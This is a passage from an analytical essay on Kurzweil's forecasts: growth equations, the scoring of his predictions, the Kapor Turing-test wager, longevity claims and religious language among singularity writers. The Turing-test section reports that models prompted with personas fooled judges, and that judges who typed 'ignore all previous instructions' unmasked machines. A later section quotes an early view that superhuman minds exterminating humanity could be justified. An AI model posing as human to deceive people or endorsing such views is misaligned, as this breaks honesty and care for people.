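The c's are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to how much already exists, like money at compound interest. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time, and V follows the same curve.

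But his data showed the doubling time getting shorter, so he added N, the amount of money that people spend on computation, and assumed that it also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people buy, which is N times V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution has an exponential inside the exponent:

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)], where A is a constant.

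This is a double exponential. Its growth rate rises steadily, but it remains finite at every date. (In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil had printed a formula of the form (a^(bt))^(ct) for this case. It multiplies out to a^(bct²), which speeds up more slowly than a double exponential.)

The only thing Kurzweil measured was the price-performance of the machines. He fitted this formula to it, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

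S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second for 1900, or about one a day, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. Its doubling time falls from 3.6 years in 1910 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, close to the rounded figures of three, two and one.

Kurzweil did not measure knowledge or estimate the constants that link it to computing power, so his equations show only how such a curve could arise. For much of the period, it probably did not arise that way. The second assumption makes computing power the only source of new knowledge, but Kurzweil himself wrote that people designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. The fall in prices before then owed little to computers helping to design computers.

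Kurzweil's equations assume that the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to spending, an assumption that also fits badly with his history of the industry. On the fitted curve, that rate roughly doubled between 1945 and 2005, so spending should have roughly doubled too. But he described the industry of the 1940s as a handful of projects, and put the resources for computation in 2005 at about a trillion dollars a year. If the curve is right, extra spending adds far less knowledge than the equations imply.

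Kurzweil also derived the double exponential without considering spending. If each addition to knowledge (W) makes the rest more useful, as each new user does in a network, the growth rate becomes dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solution is a double exponential. Both derivations give the same curve, so one cannot tell from the curve alone which cause produced it.

Kurzweil considered and rejected equations that reach infinity, as even dW/dt = W² does at a definite date. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and he thought a double exponential fit the data better. His own model stays finite largely because he assumed that computing power rises only in direct proportion to knowledge. He called this assumption conservative, since many innovations multiply one another's effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* uses the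 same variables and shows that several stronger assumptions lead to infinity.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

In his best-known illustration, Kurzweil measured the overall rate of progress by how often paradigms change, and claimed that it doubles about every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He argued that most people take an "intuitive linear" view and expect only a hundred years' worth.

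His best example of that mistake is the human genome project. By his account, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish within fifteen years. At a constant pace the work would have taken 10,000 years, but if the amount transcribed doubles every year, it takes between thirteen and fourteen. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

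The 20,000-year figure depends on how one counts. If the rate of progress is set at 1 for the year 2000 and doubles every ten years, counting each decade at its final rate gives a century's total of 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half that. The rate actually rises continuously, and integrating it gives (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years.

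| | Opening rate | Continuous | Closing rate | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 20th century, in years at the rate of 2000 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 25 (2001), about 20 (2005) |
| Progress in the 21st century, in the same years | 10,230 | 14,800 | 20,460 | about 20,000 |
| Calendar years needed for a century of progress after 2000 | 34 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Calendar years needed for the first 20 years of progress | 15 | 12.5 | 10 | 14 |

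The 2001 essay gives the total of 20,000 years without showing the calculation, but both that total and Kurzweil's "25 calendar years" for a century of progress match the closing-rate method. The Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, gives figures that also match, with 10,000 years of change in the first 90 years and 20,000 in the full hundred. The fourteen years in the last row come from the 2005 book and do not fit that method, so he did not get all his numbers from one calculation.

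Counting at the closing rate overstates the total by more than a third, but shortening the doubling time from ten years to 9.5 brings the continuous sum to about 20,000 as well, and nobody knows the doubling time that precisely. Kurzweil's claim that this century will see about a thousand times as much change as the last one holds under every counting method, because each decade has 1,024 times the progress of the decade a hundred years earlier.

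A more serious difficulty is defining a "year of progress". *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the 20,000-year claim "wildly wrong". The post says it is unclear what Kurzweil meant by progress, and takes it to be some advance in human knowledge, understanding or well-being. Computing power per dollar can be measured, but there is no agreed way to determine whether one decade's inventions amount to twice another's.

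The doubling time of a decade is also hard to reconcile with the longer record. Kurzweil wrote that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. If the time fell by a factor of 50, it halved between five and six times in a thousand years, or about once every 180 years. Halving every decade can only be a recent pace. Kurzweil acknowledges this when he adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but then the sum for this century is a long extrapolation from a short period of history.

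If a paradigm shift took four years in 2000 and the time halves every decade, a shift will take about a day and a half in 2100. Kurzweil agreed that human beings could not keep up, but he argued that machine intelligence would take over the work and the trend could continue. His law therefore depends on the faster minds it predicts, because it would fail if progress were limited to the speed of human thought.

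### From price-performance to minds

To turn a curve of computing power into a date for machine intelligence, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. In the 2005 appendix he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and kept the same year. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

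Such uncertainties hardly change his date as long as the fitted curve holds. On that curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ calculations per second around 2031, so a thousandfold error in the estimate would delay the date by only about eight years. If growth slowed to one doubling every four years, the same error would delay it by forty. From 2000 onwards he also counted the simpler calculations that networks of artificial neurons need, and estimated that they were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. That choice alone brought his dates forward by about six years.

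Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the missing software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain, or improve the scanners that image it from outside. By about 2030, he thought, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and record every connection from close by. Engineers would work out how each region processes information, then run the same methods on faster circuits. By 2005, he expected effective software models of human intelligence to arrive by the mid-2020s.

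He had two main reasons for confidence. First, some of the work had already succeeded. The engineer Lloyd Watts had modelled a large part of the human auditory system in software that could locate and identify sounds in real time, and by 2005 Kurzweil counted models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. Second, the genome is small. It holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetitive. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's initial design at roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word, and in another essay he put it at 23 million. Experience and random wiring then make the adult brain vastly more complicated than the initial design.

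The genome shows that the instructions for a brain are finite and fairly short, but people may still be unable to understand them. A short set of instructions can produce behaviour that is very hard to work out, and this set operates only inside a living embryo. The scanning argument has a similar gap. Kurzweil reported that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, but a sharper picture of the wiring does not yet explain what the wiring does.

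If someone builds a machine of human ability, Kurzweil expects it to surpass us at once, because its circuits would be millions of times faster than neurons, it would not forget, and it could copy what it learns to other machines. He gave the example of speech recognition, for which his team spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, but anyone else could then download the result in seconds.

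### His singularity and Vinge's

In 2005, Kurzweil defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He granted that growth stays finite and that its curve has no mathematical break. The change would look like a rupture only to people without enhanced minds, who could no longer follow it.

An exponential curve has no point that stands out, so Kurzweil had to choose a date for the singularity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, attributes his date of 2045 largely to an extrapolation of hardware and a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. In the appendix, for example, $1,000 should buy 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049, which is his figure for ten billion human brains. A trillion dollars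 would then buy a billion times the capacity of the human race, but the curve does not change character at a billion any more than it does at a million.

Kurzweil wrote that the trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", where they become noticeable and soon explosive. He compared this to lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. But an exponential shows an upturn at the right-hand edge of any chart, so the knee doesn't mark a special point in the trend. The lily pads surprise the owner because the lake is finite, which is also why they stop doubling once they have filled it.

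Kurzweil treated the arrival of superhuman intelligence as one more paradigm shift, whereas Vinge thought past trends would no longer be a guide after it. Kurzweil quoted Vinge and Good at length and agreed that machines would redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but wrote that his formula for the acceleration of paradigm shifts predicted this. He therefore extended the curve past the point where Vinge stopped, to the end of this century, when he expected most intelligence to be non-biological and "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than ours.

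Kurzweil also describes the period that Vinge had called unknowable. He expects people to spend most of their lives in virtual reality, to think partly with machines inside their brains, and to live as long as they choose, amid material abundance. He predicts that superhuman minds will be "devoted servants" to anyone who declines enhancement, using a trivial part of their capacity to look after humans.

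Kurzweil knew that he and Vinge disagreed on this point. He wrote that he had once ended a book with the arrival of machine intelligence because he found it hard to see any further. After two decades of thought, he considered it difficult but not impossible, since people can think abstractly enough to make "meaningful statements" about what follows. He also expected the new minds to grow out of our own. He thought future machines would be human even if they were not biological, so people would be enhancing themselves rather than handing the world over to other beings.

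That reply would only partly reassure Vinge. He expected even a mind that began as human to grow away from its former self, so its human origin would not make it predictable.

His arithmetic also describes only what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and a thousand times as fast, for whom one year would be like a millennium. With a factor of a million, an hour would bring a century of progress. But a million hours are 114 years, so speed alone accounts for that progress and the greater intelligence adds nothing.

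### What the 2024 sequel kept and changed

Nineteen years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept the law, the six epochs and his two main dates. He still gives 2029 for a machine that passes a demanding version of the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. In Turing's test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with both. Kurzweil now describes the singularity as the point when we merge with AI, by connecting our brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and expanding our intelligence millions of times.

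In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that computing price-performance was doubling about every year and that this pace was increasing. The sequel gives a slower doubling time of about sixteen months. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book appeared. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in roughly eighteen years, which agrees with the sixteen-month figure. The curve in the 2005 appendix implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period, with a doubling time of eleven months by 2023.

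Growth on this scale still supports Kurzweil against anyone who expected it to stop in 2005, but it does not support the double exponential. His chart for 1939 to 2023 shows what he calls a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is the pattern of ordinary exponential growth. In 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards. He also still describes the replacement of transistors as something in the future.

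Kurzweil is also more cautious in his introduction about what follows the singularity. He calls "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change with our present intelligence, although he expects us to improve our minds quickly enough to adapt. He warns that humanity may not survive if we handle the new technologies badly. He also writes that we "cannot say with confidence" what life will be like after the singularity, which is much closer to Vinge's position than anything Kurzweil had claimed in 2005.

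## Kurzweil's timetable to abundance and long life, and its record so far

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil is cautious about life after the singularity but much less so about the years before it, for which he still has a schedule. Enough of his earlier predictions have come due for others to check them.

### The steps to 2045

Kurzweil's schedule starts with a machine passing the Turing test in 2029. Adam Becker, an American science writer, reports in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, that Kurzweil has also repeatedly promised an AI able to "do everything that any human being can do" by that year. A machine could pass the test and still fall short of this promise, because the test covers only conversation.

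Kurzweil predicts that such machines will then speed up research in medicine and engineering. During the 2030s, he expects robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, to travel through the body and repair damage before it causes disease. Other nanobots will enter the brain and link the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to the artificial neurons in the cloud. The artificial part will keep growing while the biological part stays the same size, so he expects the artificial part to do nearly all the thinking by 2045.

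| | 2005 book | 2024 book |
|---|---|---|
| A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | 2029 |
| Nanobots work inside the brain | by the late 2020s | in the 2030s |
| The singularity | 2045 | 2045 |
| What has grown by then | machine computing power, to a billion times that of all human brains | human intelligence, by a factor of millions |

Kurzweil has delayed his date for the nanobots by up to a decade but kept the dates on either side of it. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, a talk from March 2002, Kurzweil (2002) predicted that by 2029 billions of nanobots in the capillaries of our brains would supply virtual reality for all five senses. If they arrive in the 2030s instead, the merger with machines has to happen faster than he first planned.

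The figures in the last row measure different things, so the drop from a billion to millions doesn't necessarily mean that Kurzweil lowered his forecast. But even the smaller figure would be hard to reach through better hardware alone. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, the rate given in the 2024 book, a fixed sum would buy about 55,000 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2024. If that sum paid for the equivalent of one brain in 2024, a millionfold expansion by 2045 would also require spending about eighteen times as much, or finding software that uses the hardware eighteen times as efficiently.

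### Why he expects goods to become almost free

Kurzweil's argument for post-scarcity, a state in which most goods cost almost nothing to produce, has three parts. First, information makes up more and more of what people pay for. A medicine is mostly a design that somebody had to discover, and a phone has replaced a camera, a map and a shelf of records. Second, the price of information is falling exponentially. Third, molecular manufacturing will let a desktop machine follow a design file to assemble objects molecule by molecule from cheap raw materials. Anyone with the file could then have the object for roughly the price of the materials and energy.

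The second part is the strongest. Computing, storage and communication have become much cheaper, although whether that will continue is a separate question. The argument is weaker when it moves from those prices to the cost of living. Suppose a household spends 10% of its budget on things whose price halves every year, and the price of everything else stays the same. After ten years the same purchases would cost about 90% of what they did, and another ten years would barely lower that. Falling information prices can make a household rich only if housing, food and care also become information products.

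Kurzweil (2010) acknowledged this limit in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a long review of his own forecasts. When critics asked why razors had not gone from four blades to eight if technology grows exponentially, he answered that the law of accelerating returns covers only information technologies, and that shavers are "not (yet)" one of them. He also explained that information technologies keep escaping the limits of any one method because computing, storing or sending a bit takes vanishingly few resources. That explanation does not extend to bread or bricks, since a loaf that feeds a family cannot shrink the way a circuit that stores a bit can.

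Land is even harder to make abundant. Much of the price of a city flat is for its location, and better machines do not create more locations near the centre. Kurzweil replies that people will care less about location once they can work and meet in convincing virtual reality. He may be right, and remote work has already let some people move away. But abundance would then depend on his forecast for virtual reality, which is the one he has done worst on, as the scoring of his predictions for 2019 shows.

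He has a better case on energy. Sunlight delivers thousands of times as much energy as humanity uses, and solar panels have become far cheaper, much as he expected. Household electricity bills have not fallen nearly as fast, because they also cover wires, storage and maintenance. For food and housing, he points to automated indoor farms and 3D-printed houses, which exist but supply only a tiny share of the market.

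If productivity and wages rise elsewhere in the economy, an hour of a nurse's time gets more expensive relative to other things, even though nursing has not changed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Kurzweil answers that machines will do the nursing, but that solves the problem only if robots have human dexterity and patients accept them. Machines also cannot make status abundant, since only one person can own the best house in town, so people in an abundant world could still compete bitterly over rank.

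In an early version of the argument, Kurzweil predicted that the economy would still be expanding in 2009 and that price deflation would spread from computers to the rest of the economy, because cheap computing affects nearly every industry. *The New Atlantis* singled out this forecast as a favourite from a review by Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, who had judged most of the 2009 predictions wrong. In 2009 the world was in its worst recession since the 1930s. American consumer prices fell slightly that year, mainly because the price of oil had collapsed.

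### The quarrel over molecular manufacturing

The third part of the argument requires an assembler, a machine that Drexler proposed in the 1980s. None exists, and chemists have disputed whether anyone can build one. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they handled would stick to them.

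Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and press them together. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells from genetic instructions. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water, so a machine that worked like them could make only the kinds of things that living cells make, not steel or computer chips. Drexler said his factories would use mechanical parts and no water.

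In 2005 Kurzweil sided with Drexler. He saw the ribosome as proof that nature already builds things molecule by molecule from a program, and noted that chemists had got some enzymes to work in liquids other than water. Both points are fair, and they weaken Smalley's claim that the idea is impossible. But a ribosome makes only chains of amino acids, and Kurzweil needs a machine that can make almost anything, which nobody has built as of October 2026. Nobody could tell from the debate how fast such a machine would run, how often it would make mistakes or how much energy it would use, and these figures determine whether its products would be cheap.

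### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In his review of October 2010, he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", mostly because what he had predicted was only a few years away. He marked 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. Counting the first two groups together, he claimed 127 correct predictions, or 86%.

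Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, did not trust the ratings he found online, including Kurzweil's own. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer marked all 172. Malo Bourgon organised a second group through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good works. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made more than 3,000 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the percentages.

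| Who judged | Forecasts for | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 marked 52% of them as plainly false. They were unanimous on five forecasts, all about virtual reality, and judged all five false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye. Another was that a convincing artificial sense of touch, covering the whole body, would be widely available. The volunteers gave their best mark to the forecast that an underclass would still exist. Their second-best mark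 went to a more impressive forecast for 1999, that people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost everything they did.

### How one forecast can be both right and wrong

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions and the volunteers' comes from how the predictions were worded. In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 there would be displays that project images directly onto the eyes. In his 2010 review he counted this as correct, because the US Army had used such displays for several years and the Japanese companies NEC and Brother were producing others. He pointed out that he had never said they would be common, and on that reading he was right.

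But Kurzweil had told his audience in March 2002 that computers would "disappear" by 2009. Glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas, and visiting a website would mean entering a virtual world and meeting people there. He was describing how people in general would live, and in 2009 they did not live that way. In his 2010 review he scored the weaker wording from the book, so the better-known version never counted against him.

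His forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" raises the same difficulty. He marked it correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players worn as pins and the chips in hearing aids. Most people would say that a phone in a pocket is carried rather than embedded. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suspected that Kurzweil calls a product "common" once it is on sale, whatever its price and however few people own one.

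Under such a loose reading, a forecast may already have been true when Kurzweil made it. Marcott, in *Prediction*, an article for MIT's alumni association, recalled a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* replied that if pocket devices count, computers had already disappeared by the time he gave the talk. Handspring's Treo phone and BlackBerry smartphones both came out in 2002. The forecast then predicted only that such devices would become smarter, smaller and more popular.

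He also deserves some credit that hasty critics denied him. They marked his forecast of phones that translate speech as wrong. In June 2009, by his account, nobody could buy such a phone, but by December speech translation programs were among the most popular applications on several kinds of phone. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

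The score also depends on how strict the judge is. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong marked ten predictions himself and found five of them at least partly true. He accepted a prediction that was mostly right, but another reader, who required every part to be right, would have given Kurzweil only 10% to 20%. Kurzweil could fairly object that volunteers may not know what products exist, and his review does list many obscure ones, but he is the least neutral judge of his own predictions.

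The number of predictions depends on how one divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but local roads would remain conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed forecast about roads scored one out of two. Conversely, if one failed technology makes four later statements false, a strict count includes several failures where Kurzweil might see one.

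None of these percentages reflects how hard the predictions were. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told his assessors to ignore difficulty, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. He thought that even 30% was far better than chance for forecasts this specific, and suspected that most people's 1999 guesses about 2019 would have been worse. That is plausible, but he had no comparable list from anyone else to test it against. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment", which seems fair. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later treated Kurzweil's forecasts as one of five case studies.

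Some readers think Kurzweil is right about what will happen but too early. If he is always ten years early, the human-level AI he predicted in 1999 for 2029 should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, it should arrive in 2059. But his errors do not look that regular. Another reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimates how much hardware and biology will change and does much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation arrived late, while the carbon nanotube chips he expected to be widespread by 2019 did not arrive. Applying one overall score to all his remaining dates would therefore be a mistake.

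### The wager on 2029

Kurzweil bet money on the first of those dates. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The Long Now Foundation administers the wager, and the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000.

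In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor argued that the machine would have to use text at least as competently as a person. He doubted that anything without a body, emotions and a human life could do this against a judge who knew what to ask.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A committee of three, one from each side and one neutral member, picks three judges and three people to compete with the machine. Each judge chats by text with all four candidates for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. The machine has to meet two conditions:

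- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a machine were exactly as convincing as the people, chance would decide the ranking, and the machine would rank in the bottom two in up to half of all trials. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the machine must pass.

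Researchers have not run a test on these terms, and the best-known recent test is much shorter. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people who take part in online studies for pay. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes decided which was the person. Participants played 1,023 games and typically exchanged eight messages in each.

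| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told only to seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. This was a clear advance on an earlier result. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler test, in which judges talked to one partner at a time. They took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and real people in 67%.

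A machine that matched people would score about 50%. GPT-4.5 scored well above that, so the judges must have looked for signs of humanity that it produced better than the students did. Most judges made small talk. The few who said something bizarre, or ordered their partners to ignore all previous instructions, guessed right most often. Kapor's side would surely pick judges who know such tricks and who would have two hours with each candidate.

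*Who are you?* (2026) traces the five-minute limit, which some people mistake for Turing's own pass mark, to a separate forecast he made about machines around the year 2000. His criterion was whether judges would err as often with the machine as when a man pretended to be a woman, and he set no time limit for it.

A longer test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the machine to fail because it had much less Finnish than English text to learn from and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions instead of writing a character for it themselves. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and 3 were too unsure to count.

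This is closer to the terms of the bet and weakens the objection that machines pass only because the conversations are short. But 36 games is a small sample, and judges who are right six times out of ten could easily produce the same result. Most judges also asked only about five questions. Those who relied on slang and spelling did worse than chance, while those who tested for known weaknesses of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen also mentioned an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the right slang but could not talk convincingly about fear, the kind of topic Kapor had in mind.

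Language models do less well in group tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another. The people sometimes mistook models for humans, but the human participants still had recognisable traits.

Kurzweil has been strict about claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, he posted a transcript to show how poorly it performed. He predicted a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed. His 1999 book had predicted such reports for 2019 and routine passes for 2029. That sequence now looks about right, though its first step was a little early.

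The bet is therefore still open, but Kurzweil is in a strong position to win it. In September 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put his chances at 85% in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). For long, informed and adversarial Turing tests in general, their median date was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033.

### Passing the test and doing every job

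Winning the bet would not show that a machine can do everything a person can. For example, a machine could talk like a nurse for two hours and still be unable to lift a patient. As of October 2026, no system does the full range of human work, much of which is physical.

Expert forecasts depend heavily on the definition of human-level AI. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. A year earlier, the date for an even chance had been 2060. Two years after the 2023 survey, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Kurzweil's 2029 is close to the middle of the forecasts for a long Turing test and near the early end of the researchers' forecasts for all human tasks. The researchers'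 median moved thirteen years earlier in a single year, so it is not a very solid basis for dismissing him, and the survey is now old as well.

Kurzweil may get the date right for the wrong reason. In 2002 he based his side of the bet on the expectation that studying the brain would produce the software. The models that now fool judges learned from enormous amounts of text, and building them didn't require a map of the brain. Success in 2029 would support his view that growing computing power leads to intelligent machines, but it would be little evidence for the next steps in his schedule, because those require the nanobots.

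### Nanobots and long life

The biological forecasts have done much worse. No one has nanobots in the capillaries of the brain. Some paralysed people control computers with implants, but surgeons have to place the electrodes in the brain or on its surface, and these number in the thousands at most. Kurzweil's plan requires links to vast numbers of neurons in healthy people, without surgery. Now that the date has moved to the 2030s, the forecast has not yet failed, but no trend in existing implants would produce such links within ten years.

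Kurzweil's forecasts about long life depend on what he calls "longevity escape velocity". At present, a person's remaining life expectancy falls by nearly a year with each year lived. If medicine advanced fast enough to add a full year each year, remaining life expectancy would stop falling. He expects this to happen because he thinks medicine has become an information technology. In his view, doctors until recently depended on lucky discoveries, so progress was slow and steady. Now that researchers have the genome sequence, they can design treatments on computers and test them in simulations, and he expects both methods to improve exponentially.

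The cost of reading DNA did fall as quickly as Kurzweil said. But the neuroscientist David Linden has objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding it, and that understanding grows far more slowly. Researchers also have to wait to see how long people live before they can tell whether a drug adds ten years to human life. A simulation can replace that wait only if it already captures how ageing works.

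Kurzweil has set several dates for this, and three have passed:

| When he spoke | What he expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | life expectancy above 100 by 2019 | about 79 in the United States |
| 2002 | more than a year of life expectancy gained per year "within ten years" | far less than a year per year |
| 2009 | technology able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024 | no such treatment exists |
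| 2024 | escape velocity by 2029, for those who look after themselves | open |

American life expectancy rose from about 77 years in 2002 to about 79 in 2024, or roughly a month a year. To reach escape velocity by 2029, that rate would have to rise about twelvefold in five years. Kurzweil now relies on powerful AI to speed up medicine, and it might do so a great deal, but there is no sign of such a jump in the figures so far. No one could confirm the claim in 2029 itself, because it would take many years of data on deaths to show that people had gained the time.

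At the South by Southwest festival in March 2024, someone asked Kurzweil whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years. *Machines of Loving Grace* records that he answered "Absolutely", and added that this applied to anyone still alive in five years. Even an end to ageing would not guarantee such a long life, because young adults in rich countries have a risk of death of around one in a thousand each year, much of it from accidents and violence. If everyone kept that risk, about 60% would survive another five hundred years.

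If Kurzweil dies too soon, his fallback is to leave instructions for later machines to rebuild him from his belongings and his frozen body. He wants to do something similar for his father, who died in 1970, using fifty boxes of letters, music and bills, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. He grants that a philosopher could deny that the result would be his father, but he thinks it would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived.

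## How the singularity came to be called religion and magical thinking

Kurzweil's plan to rebuild his father makes it easy to see why people compare the singularity to a religion, but they were doing so before he was famous. Some of the first to make the comparison were sympathetic to the idea and had noticed how religious its advocates could sound.

### Religious language among the advocates

In the 1993 NASA paper, Vinge wrote that he would feel more comfortable watching "these transcendental events" from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times our abilities, and a universe "filled with benevolent gods". He said he might wish to become one of these gods. He ended with a line from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who defined God as what mind becomes when it passes beyond the scale of our comprehension.

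Later writers found plenty to quote in these phrases, but none of the phrases is a premise in Vinge's argument. The benevolent gods come from a dream he expected human competition to spoil, and Dyson's definition mostly restates the claim that we could not follow a superhuman mind. Broderick (2012) looked back at the wish for a thousand years' distance and remarked that it was a millennium too late for that. In September 2005 Vinge himself passed on a joke by his friend Mike Gannis, who feared the violent instincts people would carry with them. Gannis said there was only one person he would trust to go first if we went ahead with "turning ourselves into gods".

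Yudkowsky went much further in 1998, when he was a teenager. He expected the singularity to come in two stages. First, the earliest superhuman minds would disrupt society, perhaps for a generation. Then, in what he called "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn", a program's self-improvement would accelerate out of control, possibly in a fraction of a second. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. If superhuman minds exterminated us, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that anyone raised to their level would "helpfully commit suicide".

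His reason was that if moral questions have true answers, cleverer minds are more likely to find them and act on them. He admitted that if morality is instead a product of evolution, he could be "suicidally wrong", and he accepted the risk. This looks like a creed, with an inevitable end of the world and a higher being whose judgement settles what is good. Yudkowsky later gave up the most alarming part. By 2016, when the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he thought that outcomes were "not good by default" and that making them good would take hard work.

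### Hanson's symposium of 1998

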